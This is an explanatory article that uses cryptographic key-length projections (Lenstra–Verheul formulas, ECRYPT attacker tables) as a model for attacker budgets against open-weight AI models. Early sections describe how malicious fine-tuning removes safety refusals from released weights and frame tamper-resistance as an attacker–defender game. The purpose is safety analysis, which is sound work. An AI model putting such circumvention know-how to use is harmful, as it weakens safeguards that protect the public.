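# Cryptographic key-length projections as a model for attacker budgets against open-weight AI models

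## What is a key-length projection, and why compare it with an open-weight release?

A key-length projection is an estimate of how long a cryptographic key must be to keep data secret until a given year. Cryptographers have published such estimates since the 1990s. They work out what it costs to break a key today, assume how fast that cost will fall and how much an attacker will be able to spend, and choose a length that keeps the attack too expensive until the given year. Developers of AI models face a partly similar problem. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, so any protection the model has must hold against people who attack it years later with cheaper computers and better techniques.

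### Keys and exhaustive search

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the lock's mechanism can only dial one combination after another. Trying one key after another until one works is called *exhaustive search*.

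A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the right one halfway through on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the search time; ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a $400 card with one reprogrammable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would take about 38 years and a 128-bit key about 10^23 years. But encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

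An attacker who buys twice as many chips can search the same number of keys in half the time. Any estimate of how long a key will last therefore depends on an *attacker budget*, meaning the money, computation, time and skill that the attacker is assumed to have in a given year.

Cryptographers compare systems by their *security strength*, measured in bits. A system has strength n if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n basic operations. For a cipher with no known shortcut, the strength is the key length. The scale is rough because a "basic operation" differs between systems. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that new attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for different types of algorithm.

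### Why RSA keys are so much longer

In the ciphers above, sender and receiver share one key. Public-key systems use two, a public key that encrypts and a secret key, held only by the recipient, that decrypts. RSA, the best known of these systems, depends on a large public number called the *RSA modulus*, which the recipient makes by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the secret key.

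Trying divisors one at a time would be hopeless for a 1,024-bit modulus, because there could be 2^512 candidates. But factoring has shortcuts. Dividing 4,891 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, finds the factor 67 on the nineteenth attempt. It is quicker to notice that 4,891 is 70² − 3². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), the factors are 70 − 3 and 70 + 3, or 67 and 73. This easy version works because the two primes are close together. The best modern methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the modulus, which works however far apart the primes are.

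Adding one bit to an RSA modulus falls far short of doubling the attacker's work, and the proportional gain shrinks as keys grow. *ECRYPT2 Yearly Report on Algorithms and Keysizes (2011-2012)*, by a European network of cryptographers (Smart, Babbage and colleagues, 2012), estimates that a 1,024-bit RSA key has only 73 bits of strength. It puts the modulus needed for 80 bits of strength at 1,248 bits, for 128 at 3,248, and for 256 at 15,424. NIST asks for slightly less for 128 bits of strength, a modulus of 3,072 bits.

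Long RSA keys also slow down their users. With symmetric ciphers, which use a shared key, a user can pick a very conservative length and stop thinking about it. In the 2004 handbook chapter *Key Lengths*, Lenstra notes that with RSA even a length everyone agreed was conservative might be impractical, so an accurate forecast matters much more.

### Two ways an attack gets cheaper

As computing gets cheaper, the cost of every attack falls. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government published in 1977, isolates this effect, because by 2004 nobody had found a better general attack on it than exhaustive search. Lenstra measures the cost of an attack in *dollar-days*, the price of the equipment multiplied by the days it has to run. In 1980, a $50 million machine was estimated to need two days to find a DES key, or 100 million dollar-days. A 1993 design needed about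 150,000 dollar-days, which made the same attack more than 600 times cheaper.

The other cause is *cryptanalytic progress*, meaning better attack methods, which make an attack faster on the same hardware. In the standard example, factoring, Smart and colleagues estimate that the number field sieve, the fastest method known when they wrote, would factor a 1,024-bit number about a thousand times faster than its predecessor, the quadratic sieve. That speedup removes about ten bits of strength from RSA and its close relatives but does not affect a cipher like DES, whereas cheaper computing weakens every system at once.

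Growth in computing power is also easier to predict than mathematical discovery. Lenstra suggests that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months, may be partly self-fulfilling, because it helps guide the improvements that keep it true. Nothing comparable sets the pace of mathematical discovery. A projection still has to estimate that pace, usually by assuming that the future will resemble the past.

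### Recorded ciphertext

Users can switch to longer keys when the old ones begin to look weak, but this doesn't protect messages they have already sent. An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message (the *ciphertext*), store it, and decrypt it years later when the attack has become affordable. The mathematician Andrew Regenscheid gives the current name for this tactic, "harvest now, decrypt later", in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*. People usually use the phrase with quantum computers in mind, but the tactic works just as well for someone waiting for ordinary computers to get cheaper.

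A key therefore has to withstand the attackers of the last year in which the secret still matters. The number of years for which a secret must hold is its *protection lifetime*. Blaze and colleagues give examples ranging from a bank transfer, which is exposed only briefly, to a company's strategic plans (a few years), a drug design (often decades) and a medical record (the patient's whole life). They made a key-length projection in its simplest form, recommending at least 75 bits for data that needed protection in 1996 and at least 90 for data that had to stay secret for another twenty years. About 14 of the extra bits came from Moore's law. They added nothing specific for better methods, though they called it rash to assume that no shortcut exists.

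Lenstra singles out long-term confidential storage as the hardest case. When someone discovers a weakness in a cipher, its users can normally modify it, replace it or lengthen the keys. They cannot do this for stored data that an outsider may already have obtained, because the system and the key were fixed when the data was encrypted, and both have to last as long as the secret does. Smart and colleagues similarly note that confidentiality, once lost, "is gone forever". They contrast it with digital signatures, which the signer can renew with a longer key if the old one starts to look weak. Designers of a system that protects secrets therefore have to concentrate on preventing failures, rather than on detecting and recovering from them as they could with signatures.

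Before choosing a key length, Smart and colleagues ask how long the protection must last, whether any attack beats exhaustive search, who the attacker is and what resources they have, how those resources will grow, and how far methods will improve. The answers to the last three are assumptions. Designers then usually add a *security margin*, a gap between the resources an attack should require and those the attacker should have, in case the assumptions prove too optimistic.

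### Open-weight models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Expensive training produces these weights. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the file on its own servers, so it can filter requests, ban users, and patch or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, so its developer gives up those controls over every downloaded copy.

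A developer cannot reverse an open-weight release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", since people can keep and share copies indefinitely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again afterwards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Neither measure removes the model from an attacker who already has a copy.

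Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training. *Further training*, or fine-tuning, means continuing the training process on examples of one's own choosing. The UK institute reports that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current safeguards of this type. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys the wider set of defences and finds none that gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who could never have done it themselves.

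So an open model's refusals count for little, and the important question is what an attacker could get out of the weights. *Elicitation* means getting the most out of a given model, whether through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. An ordinary test, in which evaluators question the model as released, gives only a lower bound on what elicitation might reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for assessing the harm an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to carry out such attacks themselves before release, and they describe the results as a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. That description seems generous, because a simulated attack shows only what one team managed with the methods of the day, and a later team with better methods may manage more.

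A developer who wants to argue that a release is safe can still make an *inability claim*, a claim that the model cannot give a specified kind of attacker a specified dangerous capability. For example, a developer might claim that a five-person team with $100,000 could not turn the weights into a system that breaks into hospital networks on its own. The claim would normally form part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It depends on the *circumvention cost*, the least an attacker must spend to get the specified capability from the released weights. This corresponds to the cost of breaking a key in cryptography.

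### One move for the defender, years for the attacker

Downloaded weights resemble recorded ciphertext because the defender must choose the protection before release, and the attacker then has years to break it. If attacks get cheaper during those years, the defender can't change the file in response. A longer key protects only later messages, just as a better safeguard protects only later models. A model that stays on its developer's servers is closer to a digital signature, because the developer can notice a failure and repair it.

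This comparison still needs to be tested, and it could fail in several places. Most obviously, a cryptographer can add bits to a key with little extra computing, and nobody has found a similarly easy way to make a model more resistant to attack. Other parts of the comparison carry over easily. Blaze and colleagues considered attackers ranging from hobbyists to intelligence agencies with $300 million to spend, and Tse and colleagues use a similar range, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. Cheaper computing makes further training less expensive for every model already released, just as it makes exhaustive search less expensive against every cipher. A new factoring method threatens only RSA and related systems, but it is less clear that a new elicitation method would work on only one kind of model.

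*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes the problem as a game of two moves. A defender releases a language model with a safeguard built into its weights, and an adversary with full access to those weights and a limited amount of computing then tries to remove it. The limit might be 500 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. The paper also assumes that the adversary will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since anyone able to do that could train a model without safeguards instead. These limits amount to an attacker budget, but they are not tied to a date. Five hundred steps will take the same amount of computing in 2031 as today, but far more people may be able to afford it.

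## How does the Lenstra–Verheul method turn assumptions about attackers into key lengths?

Blaze and colleagues used both calculation and judgement to arrive at 90 bits for secrets that had to last until 2016. In 2001, Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* replaced most of the judgement with formulas that anyone could rerun with different assumptions. They wrote for designers who wanted a conservative key length for the next 20 to 30 years. In *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Smart and Thomé (2021) call their work the first systematic attempt to measure the relative difficulty of different cryptographic problems.

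The calculation has four inputs. The *life span* is how long protection must last, which the user supplies as a final year. The *security margin* is how infeasible an attack has to be. The *computing environment* covers how fast computers get cheaper and how fast attackers' budgets grow, and *cryptanalysis* covers how fast attack methods improve. Lenstra and Verheul fixed their assumptions before computing any key lengths. In slides for a talk with the same title as their paper, they list a further step, adjusting the assumptions until the results look acceptable, and say they did not take it.

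### Trust in DES as the security margin

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, a plain-language summary of their method, Lenstra and Verheul (1999) call it virtually impossible for a company to set its margin by working out who might attack it and what they could spend. Companies struggle to identify their attackers, and gauging an attacker's power is even harder.

Another option would be to require a key a million times harder to break than the largest key publicly broken so far. Lenstra and Verheul object that the factor of a million is arbitrary, that some users would always want a different one, and that for some systems nobody had published a large attack to use as a baseline. They also doubt that the largest published break shows what attackers can do.

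Lenstra and Verheul asked users until what year they were willing to trust DES, the 56-bit government cipher. Most business users could answer, if only because their company had used DES until a certain date. The year a user names is the security margin, written *s*. Because the amount of work needed to find a DES key is well known, that year identifies an amount of work the user considered safely out of reach at the time. The rest of the method carries this amount forward in time.

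The default year is 1982 because the US government published DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years, and Lenstra and Verheul assumed that it was good enough for commercial use at least until the first review. They assumed this even though they say some organisations could have afforded the $50 million machine of 1980, which would have broken DES in two days. Choosing 1982 does not imply that DES became vulnerable that year, since a responsible user stops relying on a cipher well before expecting it to fail.

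Anchoring on DES also accounts for partial attacks. Someone who searches 1% of the keys has a 1% chance of finding the right one, and anyone who trusted DES had already accepted that risk. Partial attacks on RSA are even less of a worry, because the best attack produces nothing until it is finished. But if companies were wrong to trust DES in 1982, the same misjudgement is built into every later key length.

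To project the DES effort to later years, Lenstra and Verheul measure work in *Mips Years*. One Mips Year is the work that a VAX 11/780, a computer from 1977, does in a year. They estimate that a software search for a DES key takes 500,000 Mips Years. By their convention, a typical 1999 PC does 450 Mips Years of work in a year, so the search would take one such PC about 1,100 years.

### Computers, budgets and methods

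For computers, Lenstra and Verheul assume that the processing power and memory a dollar buys will double every 18 months. They compared this with designs for DES-cracking machines. A 1980 design, scaled down to $1 million, would have needed 100 days to search for a key. Thirteen years of doubling makes it about 400 times faster, which cuts the search to six hours, and a detailed $1 million design from 1993 needed three and a half. The same extrapolation gives 4.6 hours for a $130,000 machine in 1998, but the machine engineers built for that money needed 112 hours, which is 24 times as long, a difference of about four and a half bits. Lenstra and Verheul attribute the gap to the machine's small scale, which made it inefficient for its price.

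Lenstra and Verheul assume that attackers' budgets double every ten years, because the US gross national product had been doing roughly that. Before adjusting for inflation, it was about $1.6 trillion in 1975, $4.2 trillion in 1985 and $7.3 trillion in 1995. A country's income is a poor guide to what an intelligence agency or a criminal group will spend on breaking keys, but this assumption matters less than the others because it adds only one bit per decade.

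Lenstra and Verheul assume that attack methods against ciphers like DES will not improve. They reason that users will replace a cipher if someone finds a serious weakness in it, though replacing it does not protect ciphertext that attackers have already recorded.

Factoring is different because its methods had been improving for decades. Lenstra and Verheul list fifteen developments since the early 1970s, from the continued fraction method to better ways of running the number field sieve on many computers. They estimate that these developments together had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. They therefore assume by default that every 18 months, better methods will halve the work of factoring a given number.

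Lenstra and Verheul had no trend to extrapolate for elliptic-curve systems, a newer kind of public-key cryptography, because nobody had made substantial progress against well-chosen curves. Some researchers still distrusted such a young field, so Lenstra and Verheul gave two columns of key lengths, one assuming no progress and the other assuming progress at the same rate as in factoring, and let readers choose a value between them. They acknowledged that a real advance would probably break these systems outright rather than weaken them gradually, in which case neither column would help.

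### The formulas

The central quantity is the number of Mips Years that should be out of an attacker's reach in year *y*. Lenstra and Verheul call it IMY, for "infeasible number of Mips Years":

IMY(y) = 5 × 10^5 × 2^(12(y − s)/m) × 2^(t(y − s)/b)

- 5 × 10^5 is the work of finding a DES key, in Mips Years.
- *y* is the last year in which the data must stay protected.
- *s* is the year until which the user trusted DES (default 1982).
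- *m* is the number of months in which computing power doubles (default 18).
- *b* is the number of years in which an attacker's budget doubles (default 10).
- *t* is a switch. With *t* = 1, the default, *m* describes the computing power a dollar buys, so growing budgets have to be counted separately. With *t* = 0, *m* describes all the computing power an attacker can get, whatever its price, and the budget term disappears.

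The first exponent is the number of times computing power doubles between *s* and *y*, and the second is the number of times the budget doubles.

For a symmetric cipher, each doubling of the attacker's power costs the defender one bit:

key length = 56 + (y − s)(12/m + t/b) − log2(v)

Here *v* is how many times slower the cipher is than DES. A cipher that takes twice as long per key also takes twice as long to search, so its key can be one bit shorter. The default value of *v* is 1, and for real ciphers the correction is tiny.

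RSA needs a further ingredient, because an extra bit in the modulus does not double the work. Lenstra and Verheul use a standard estimate of how the running time of the number field sieve grows with the number *n* to be factored, where ln is the natural logarithm:

L[n] = e^(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

L is unreliable as a count of operations. For the 512-bit modulus that a team factored in August 1999 it gives about 2 × 10^19, when the team needed fewer than 3 × 10^17. Ratios of L work better, at least for numbers of similar size. If L is ten times larger for one modulus than for another, it should take about ten times as long to factor. Lenstra and Verheul therefore start from the 1999 factorisation, which took just under 10^4 Mips Years, and look for the smallest modulus length *k* that satisfies the following condition (rearranged here from their version):

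L[2^k] / L[2^512] ≥ (IMY(y) / 10^4) × 2^(12(y − 1999)/r)

The left side is how many times harder a *k*-bit modulus is to factor than a 512-bit one, using the methods of 1999. The right side is how many times harder it has to be. The last factor allows for better methods after 1999, which halve the work every *r* months (default 18).

### The year 2020, worked through

Suppose that in 2000 a company wants to keep data secret for twenty years. From 1982 to 2020 is 38 years. Computing power per dollar doubles 38 × 12/18 = 25.3 times in that period, and budgets double 38/10 = 3.8 times, which makes 29.1 doublings altogether. An attacker in 2020 can therefore do about 590 million times as much work as one in 1982. Multiplying by the DES effort gives

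IMY(2020) = 5 × 10^5 × 2^29.13 ≈ 2.94 × 10^14 Mips Years

or about 650 billion years on the PC of 1999.

The symmetric key needs 56 + 29.13 = 85.13 bits, which rounds up to 86.

For RSA, 2.94 × 10^14 Mips Years is 2.94 × 10^10 times the work of factoring a 512-bit modulus in 1999. Better methods halve the work of factoring 14 times in the 21 years from 1999 to 2020, so the modulus has to be another 2^14 = 16,384 times harder to factor. Altogether, it must be about 4.8 × 10^14 times harder to factor than a 512-bit modulus, which requires at least 1,881 bits.

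The final 1 has little significance. Lenstra and Verheul agreed that such figures suggest a precision they do not have, but left them unrounded because rounding up the long RSA keys more coarsely than the short elliptic-curve ones might have looked like a bias against RSA. They also wanted to avoid reinforcing the common misconception that RSA key lengths must be a multiple of 32 or some similar number.

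The starting point affects the result more than rounding does. Lenstra and Verheul report that their table hardly changes if the calculation begins with an earlier factoring record, and they take this as support for the 18-month rate. For 2020, starting from the 1994 factorisation of a 429-bit number gives about 1,860 bits, very close to the table's 1,881. Starting from the 1988 factorisation of a 333-bit number gives about 2,060 bits, which is 9% longer than the table's figure and means about twenty times as much work for the attacker. The past trend therefore supports the assumed rate only approximately.

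### Changing the assumptions

A user who disagrees with a default can replace it, and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) provides an online calculator that applies the equations with the new value. The table shows the formulas' results for 2020 when one assumption changes and the rest stay at their defaults. The altered RSA lengths are rounded to the nearest five bits.

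| Assumption changed | Symmetric key (bits) | RSA modulus (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 1,881 |
| The user trusted DES until 1995 | 76 | 1,515 |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 24 months | 79 | 1,645 |
| Attackers' budgets do not grow | 82 | 1,735 |
| Factoring methods take 36 months to halve the work | 86 | 1,620 |
| Factoring methods stop improving in 1999 | 86 | 1,380 |

For symmetric keys, the choice of anchor year makes the largest difference. Someone who trusted DES and its 56-bit key until 1995, 13 years later than the default, can use the key length that the default gives for a date 13 years earlier.

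The same change shifts the RSA requirement by only about seven years. Trusting DES for longer lowers the amount of work a key must withstand, but it doesn't slow improvements in factoring methods. Lenstra and Verheul calculate that, with the other defaults unchanged, each extra year of trust in DES delays the RSA requirement by 23/43 of a year.

About 500 of the 1,881 bits depend entirely on the forecast that factoring methods will keep improving, which is the least supported forecast in the method.

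### Lower bounds and secret attacks

Lenstra and Verheul describe their figures as lower bounds, meaning that a key of at least the stated length should give at least the stated protection. A key that is too short may expose the data, which is worse than the loss of some speed from a key that is slightly too long. So when they had to choose between estimates of an attack's cost, they usually took one they knew to be too low.

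Lenstra and Verheul also chose not to recommend shorter RSA keys on the basis of practical obstacles to factoring. The number field sieve has two main stages. Any number of separate computers can share the first, called *sieving*, because they hardly need to communicate. The second, the *matrix step*, solves an enormous system of equations and is much harder to divide up. In 1999 many people saw the matrix step as the main barrier to factoring larger numbers, but Lenstra and Verheul thought it imprudent to rely on this barrier because they expected engineers to find a way round it.

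Not all of Lenstra and Verheul's choices are conservative. The figure of 10^4 Mips Years slightly overstates the work of the 1999 factorisation, and L somewhat exaggerates how quickly factoring gets harder as numbers grow. Both errors make RSA look stronger than it is. Lenstra and Verheul acknowledge that their RSA lengths should be a little greater, but they leave that correction to anyone who rounds the lengths up.

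After a 512-bit modulus was factored in 1999, people could argue that 1,024 bits must be safe for a long time. Lenstra and Verheul reject this argument because they assume that secret work is many years ahead of published work. They tell a story about Michael Wiener, who designed the $1 million DES machine of 1993. After he presented it at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. The story is hearsay, and they tell it as entertainment, but it shows why they used published attacks only to measure how much work an attack takes, and not to judge what attackers could already do.

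This leaves a gap on the RSA side, where the starting point is still a published factorisation and the rate of improvement comes from published methods. If an intelligence agency had a far better factoring method in 1999, the RSA lengths would have been too short from the start. The DES anchor would not correct for this, because a company's willingness to trust DES has no bearing on how hard factoring is.

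### Equal work or equal cost

The recommended lengths for a given year are *computationally equivalent*, so breaking a key of any of these lengths takes about the same number of Mips Years. But the cost of a Mips Year depends on the hardware an attack needs. Cheap special-purpose chips that need almost no memory can search for DES keys, while the number field sieve ran on ordinary computers with a lot of memory. Two systems are *cost equivalent* if the hardware needed to break them in the same time costs the same.

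Robert Silverman, of RSA Security's research arm, thought cost was the right measure. In *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths*, Silverman (2000) calculated that sieving for a 1,024-bit modulus would need about 170 gigabytes of memory in each machine. At 50 cents a megabyte, $10 million would buy little more than a hundred such machines. The matrix step would need around six terabytes in a tightly connected computer, and Silverman knew of no such computer.

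Silverman also found it "baffling" that Lenstra and Verheul thought 1,024-bit RSA keys would be safe only until 2002, and expected such keys to last at least another twenty years. In the 2001 paper, Lenstra and Verheul reply that they had not predicted this. Their table implies that breaking a 1,024-bit key in 2002 will take as much work, relative to what attackers can do, as breaking DES did in 1982. A user who was happy with DES in 1990 can keep using the key after 2002. They are right about this, and Silverman misunderstands the anchor year when he objects that nobody broke DES until 1997. His objection about memory is stronger. Lenstra and Verheul answer it with another forecast, that future computers will have enough memory if it keeps growing as fast as processing speed, because the sieve's memory needs grow only with the square root of its running time.

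Lenstra and Verheul also offer a way to adjust their figures for hardware cost. If a basic PC costs $100, they estimate that a Mips Year on PCs costs about 2,600 times as much as one on special-purpose DES hardware. A modulus can then be about 2,600 times easier to factor and still cost as much to break. This is equivalent to using the RSA length for eight years earlier, which lowers the 2020 requirement from 1,881 bits to 1,472. They warn that the 2,600 figure deserves "a large grain of salt", partly because it assumes that nobody can build effective special-purpose hardware for factoring.

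Lenstra and Verheul preferred to count computation because analysts can measure it without many subjective choices. Lenstra repeats in *Unbelievable Security* that hardware prices are impossible to determine precisely. His 2001 figures for AES-128, the 128-bit version of the cipher that replaced DES, match it to an RSA modulus of about 3,200 bits by computation and about 2,650 by cost. The disagreement looks larger when RSA moduli are converted to symmetric key lengths. A 1,024-bit modulus was equivalent to a symmetric key of about 74 bits by Lenstra and Verheul's count of computation and 85 by their estimate of cost, while Silverman's figures put a 1,020-bit modulus at 96. The difference between 74 and 96 bits is a factor of about four million. These experts used the same algorithm and the same 1999 factorisation, so the difference comes from how they priced an attack rather than from their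 forecasts.

### The 2004 revision

Three years later, Lenstra's handbook chapter *Key Lengths* rebuilt the method around cost. It still uses DES in 1982 as the anchor, but measures the cost of breaking it in dollar-days. The 1980 design required 100 million dollar-days, which two years of cheaper computing reduce to about 40 million. The chapter defines a system as adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year would still cost about 40 million dollar-days, equivalent to running a $40 million machine for a day or a $110,000 machine for a year.

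The attacker's budget no longer grows, so the formula for the required security strength, λ, becomes simpler:

λ(y) = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

For 2020, the 2004 version gives 81.3 bits, rounded up to 82, instead of 86. Giry and Bulens consider this version easier to understand because it has fewer parameters. Users can still change the year until which they trusted DES. Replacing 1982 with 1990 lowers the threshold to one million dollar-days, because a DES search had become that much cheaper by then.

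For RSA, Lenstra replaced the 2001 method's starting point, a factorisation that a team had carried out, with an estimate for a machine that existed only as a design. In 2003 a group that included Lenstra had estimated that a special-purpose machine costing at most $1 million could factor a 1,024-bit modulus within a year, or roughly 400 million dollar-days. The estimate covered only the sieving stage, though Lenstra expected the matrix step to add little.

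Lenstra then combined the two trends that make factoring cheaper. Equipment costs halve every 18 months, and so, independently, does the work that the best methods require. Together they halve the cost of factoring a given modulus every nine months, which Lenstra called the "double Moore factoring law". Under this rule the cost of factoring a 1,024-bit modulus falls from 400 million dollar-days to 40 million in two and a half years, so a 1,024-bit key gives adequate protection until 2006. In general, a modulus of *b* bits is adequate until year *y* if

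400 × L(2^b) / L(2^1024) ≥ 40 × 2^(4(y − 2004)/3)

with both sides in millions of dollar-days.

L has the same form as before, but it now describes cost instead of running time, and one of two values replaces the constant 1.9229. The value 2.852 applies if attackers use sieving, which needs so much memory that the cost rises steeply as the modulus grows. The cost rises more slowly with 1.976, which applies if attackers replace the sieve with a method that needs less memory. Lenstra calls the lower value the prudent choice because it makes long keys cheaper to break and so leads to longer recommended keys.

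| Method | Symmetric, 2020 | RSA, 2020 | Symmetric, 2030 | RSA, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, equal computation | 86 | 1,881 | 93 | 2,493 |
| 2001, equal cost | 86 | 1,472 | 93 | 2,016 |
| 2004, prudent (1.976) | 82 | 1,569 | 88 | 2,064 |
| 2004, optimistic (2.852) | 82 | 1,387 | 88 | 1,698 |

The recommended RSA length for 2030 fell from 2,493 bits to 2,064 or 1,698, although Lenstra had not become more optimistic about the pace of factoring research. Most of the drop to 2,064 comes from measuring attacks in dollars instead of operations, since the 2001 paper already gave 2,016 bits for users who wanted equal cost. Fixing the attacker's budget also shortened the keys, while accounting for special-purpose factoring machines lengthened them. The 366-bit difference between 2,064 and 1,698 depends on which design for such a machine attackers will eventually find cheapest.

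Lenstra called the figures today's best estimates, which "may have to be revised tomorrow". He considered predictions of security levels more than a few decades ahead wishful thinking.

### Bits per year

The defaults can be boiled down to a yearly rate. In the 2001 formulas, an attacker's computing power per dollar doubles 12/18 times a year and the budget doubles 1/10 times a year. Since each doubling costs one bit,

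12/18 + 1/10 = 23/30 ≈ 0.77 bits a year

In the Lenstra–Verheul model, attackers become about 1.7 times more powerful every year, or roughly 200 times in a decade. A symmetric key must therefore grow by about 0.77 bits a year to stay equally hard to break.

Against RSA they also gain from better factoring methods, which add another 12/18:

23/30 + 12/18 = 43/30 ≈ 1.43 bits a year

That is a factor of 2.7 a year, or about 20,000 in a decade. The 2004 version keeps budgets fixed, so its rates are slightly lower, at 0.67 and 1.33 doublings a year.

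The 1.43 bits measure security strength, not modulus length. Each year's RSA keys must be 2.7 times harder to factor than the previous year's, judged by the methods of a fixed date. Each additional bit of modulus adds less strength than the one before, so the modulus must grow by larger and larger steps to maintain this rate. In the 2001 table, the RSA modulus grows by 38 bits between 2000 and 2001, 56 between 2019 and 2020, and 77 between 2039 and 2040.

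## How do ECRYPT and NIST set levels and expiry dates?

An organisation can look up a key length in an official table instead of running Lenstra and Verheul's formulas. ECRYPT, the European network behind Smart and colleagues' 2012 report, lists attackers with their budgets and gives a minimum key length against each. NIST, whose standards US federal agencies must follow, assigns each algorithm a security strength and publishes the year in which that strength stops being acceptable. Its tables don't include attackers or budgets.

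### Attackers and their budgets

ECRYPT's list of attackers goes back to Blaze and colleagues, who described six in 1996. For each one, they estimated what hardware the budget would buy, how fast it would search, and how long a key would have to be to resist it. Smart and colleagues kept the budgets, raised the key lengths and added a seventh attacker, who steals computing power with malicious software.

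| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key, 1996 | Minimum key, 1996 (bits) | Minimum key, 2012 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | almost none | infeasible | 45 | 58 |
| Hacker with a reprogrammable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 | 63 |
| Hacker using malware | none | not listed | not listed | 77 |
| Small organisation | $10,000 | 18 months | 55 | 69 |
| Medium organisation | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 | 69 |
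| Large organisation | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 | 78 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 | 84 |

Attackers with bigger budgets can also buy better tools. A $10 custom chip could test keys about seven times as fast as a $200 reprogrammable one, but designing it was only worthwhile if many were made. Blaze and colleagues estimated that finding a 56-bit key would cost $5,000 with reprogrammable chips and $38 with custom ones, assuming the hardware runs constantly for three years. The choice of chip can matter more than the budget. The 60-bit figure for a medium organisation is based on reprogrammable chips, which would take most of a year to find a 60-bit key. Blaze and colleagues thought the same $300,000 could also buy custom chips, which would take about two days.

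Even the longest key in the 1996 column only makes an attack expensive. At 75 bits, the intelligence agency would need about 70 days and $19 million to find each key, so it could find five a year. Blaze and colleagues judged that few targets would be worth that much. Because long keys burden users so little, they recommended 75 bits for everyone instead of matching the key to the attacker each user expected. They also recommended 90 bits for twenty years of protection, which had to cover both the working life of the equipment and the time the secrets had to be kept.

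Blaze and colleagues' standard is stricter than Lenstra and Verheul's. For 1996, it is 75 bits, while Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 67. Projected back to 1975, when DES was proposed, the 75 bits becomes 61, so by that standard the 56-bit DES key was five bits too short from the start. Lenstra and Verheul treat DES as good enough until 1982 by default.

For the 2012 figures, Smart and colleagues added about eight bits to every row for cheaper hardware, following Moore's law. They thought graphics cards, which had turned out to be very good at trying keys, could justify another five bits. The rows for attackers who use ordinary PCs rose by 13 or 14 bits, and the rows for attackers who rely on specialised chips rose by eight or nine. This difference probably explains why small and medium organisations both ended up at 69 bits, even though a medium organisation has thirty times the budget,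 which should be worth about five bits.

The attacker with malware has no money but controls other people's computers. The Conficker worm had infected 12 million PCs at its height. Smart and colleagues calculated that a worm on 0.1% to 1% of the internet's computers, using less than 1% of each one's processing power for about a day, could find a key of 56 to 64 bits. To allow for such attacks, they added about 20 bits to the hacker's figure. This puts the attacker with malware eight bits above an organisation with $300,000, so an attacker budget counted only in dollars would miss this threat.

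The 2012 figures were somewhat out of date when they appeared. The eight bits added to the 1996 figures correspond to twelve years of Moore's law, which brings them up to only 2008. Smart and colleagues also used 2008 when they checked the adjustment against Lenstra and Verheul's results. Adjusting for the full sixteen years to 2012 would have added between ten and eleven bits. They also noted that inflation could have doubled the 1996 budgets, which would add one more bit, but they left the budgets unchanged. With both corrections, the figure for the intelligence agency would be about 87 bits instead of 84.

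### From months to decades

The 2012 minimums protect data for only a few months. For longer periods, Smart and colleagues define a set of levels.

| Level (bits) | Protection lifetime | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | up to 4 years | smallest general-purpose level |
| 96 | about 10 years | legacy standard |
| 112 | about 20 years | medium-term protection |
| 128 | about 30 years | long-term protection, recommended for general use |
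| 256 | "foreseeable future" | also good against quantum computers, except in systems such as RSA |

ECRYPT also lists levels of 32, 64 and 72 bits for systems that cannot support more, such as links with very little bandwidth. It wanted to describe what weak protection can still do, instead of drawing a single line between secure and insecure.

Under Moore's law, the key length needed to withstand the intelligence agency grows by two bits every three years, so a key would need about 91 bits to last ten years, 97 to last twenty and 104 to last thirty. The levels set for those periods are 96, 112 and 128 bits. Smart and colleagues call 112 and 128 slightly conservative, but kept them because well-tested standard ciphers of those strengths already existed. The security margin therefore grows from 5 bits at ten years to 24 at thirty. A growing margin makes sense because forecasts get less reliable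 with time, but its size depends on which ciphers were available rather than on an estimate of forecast error.

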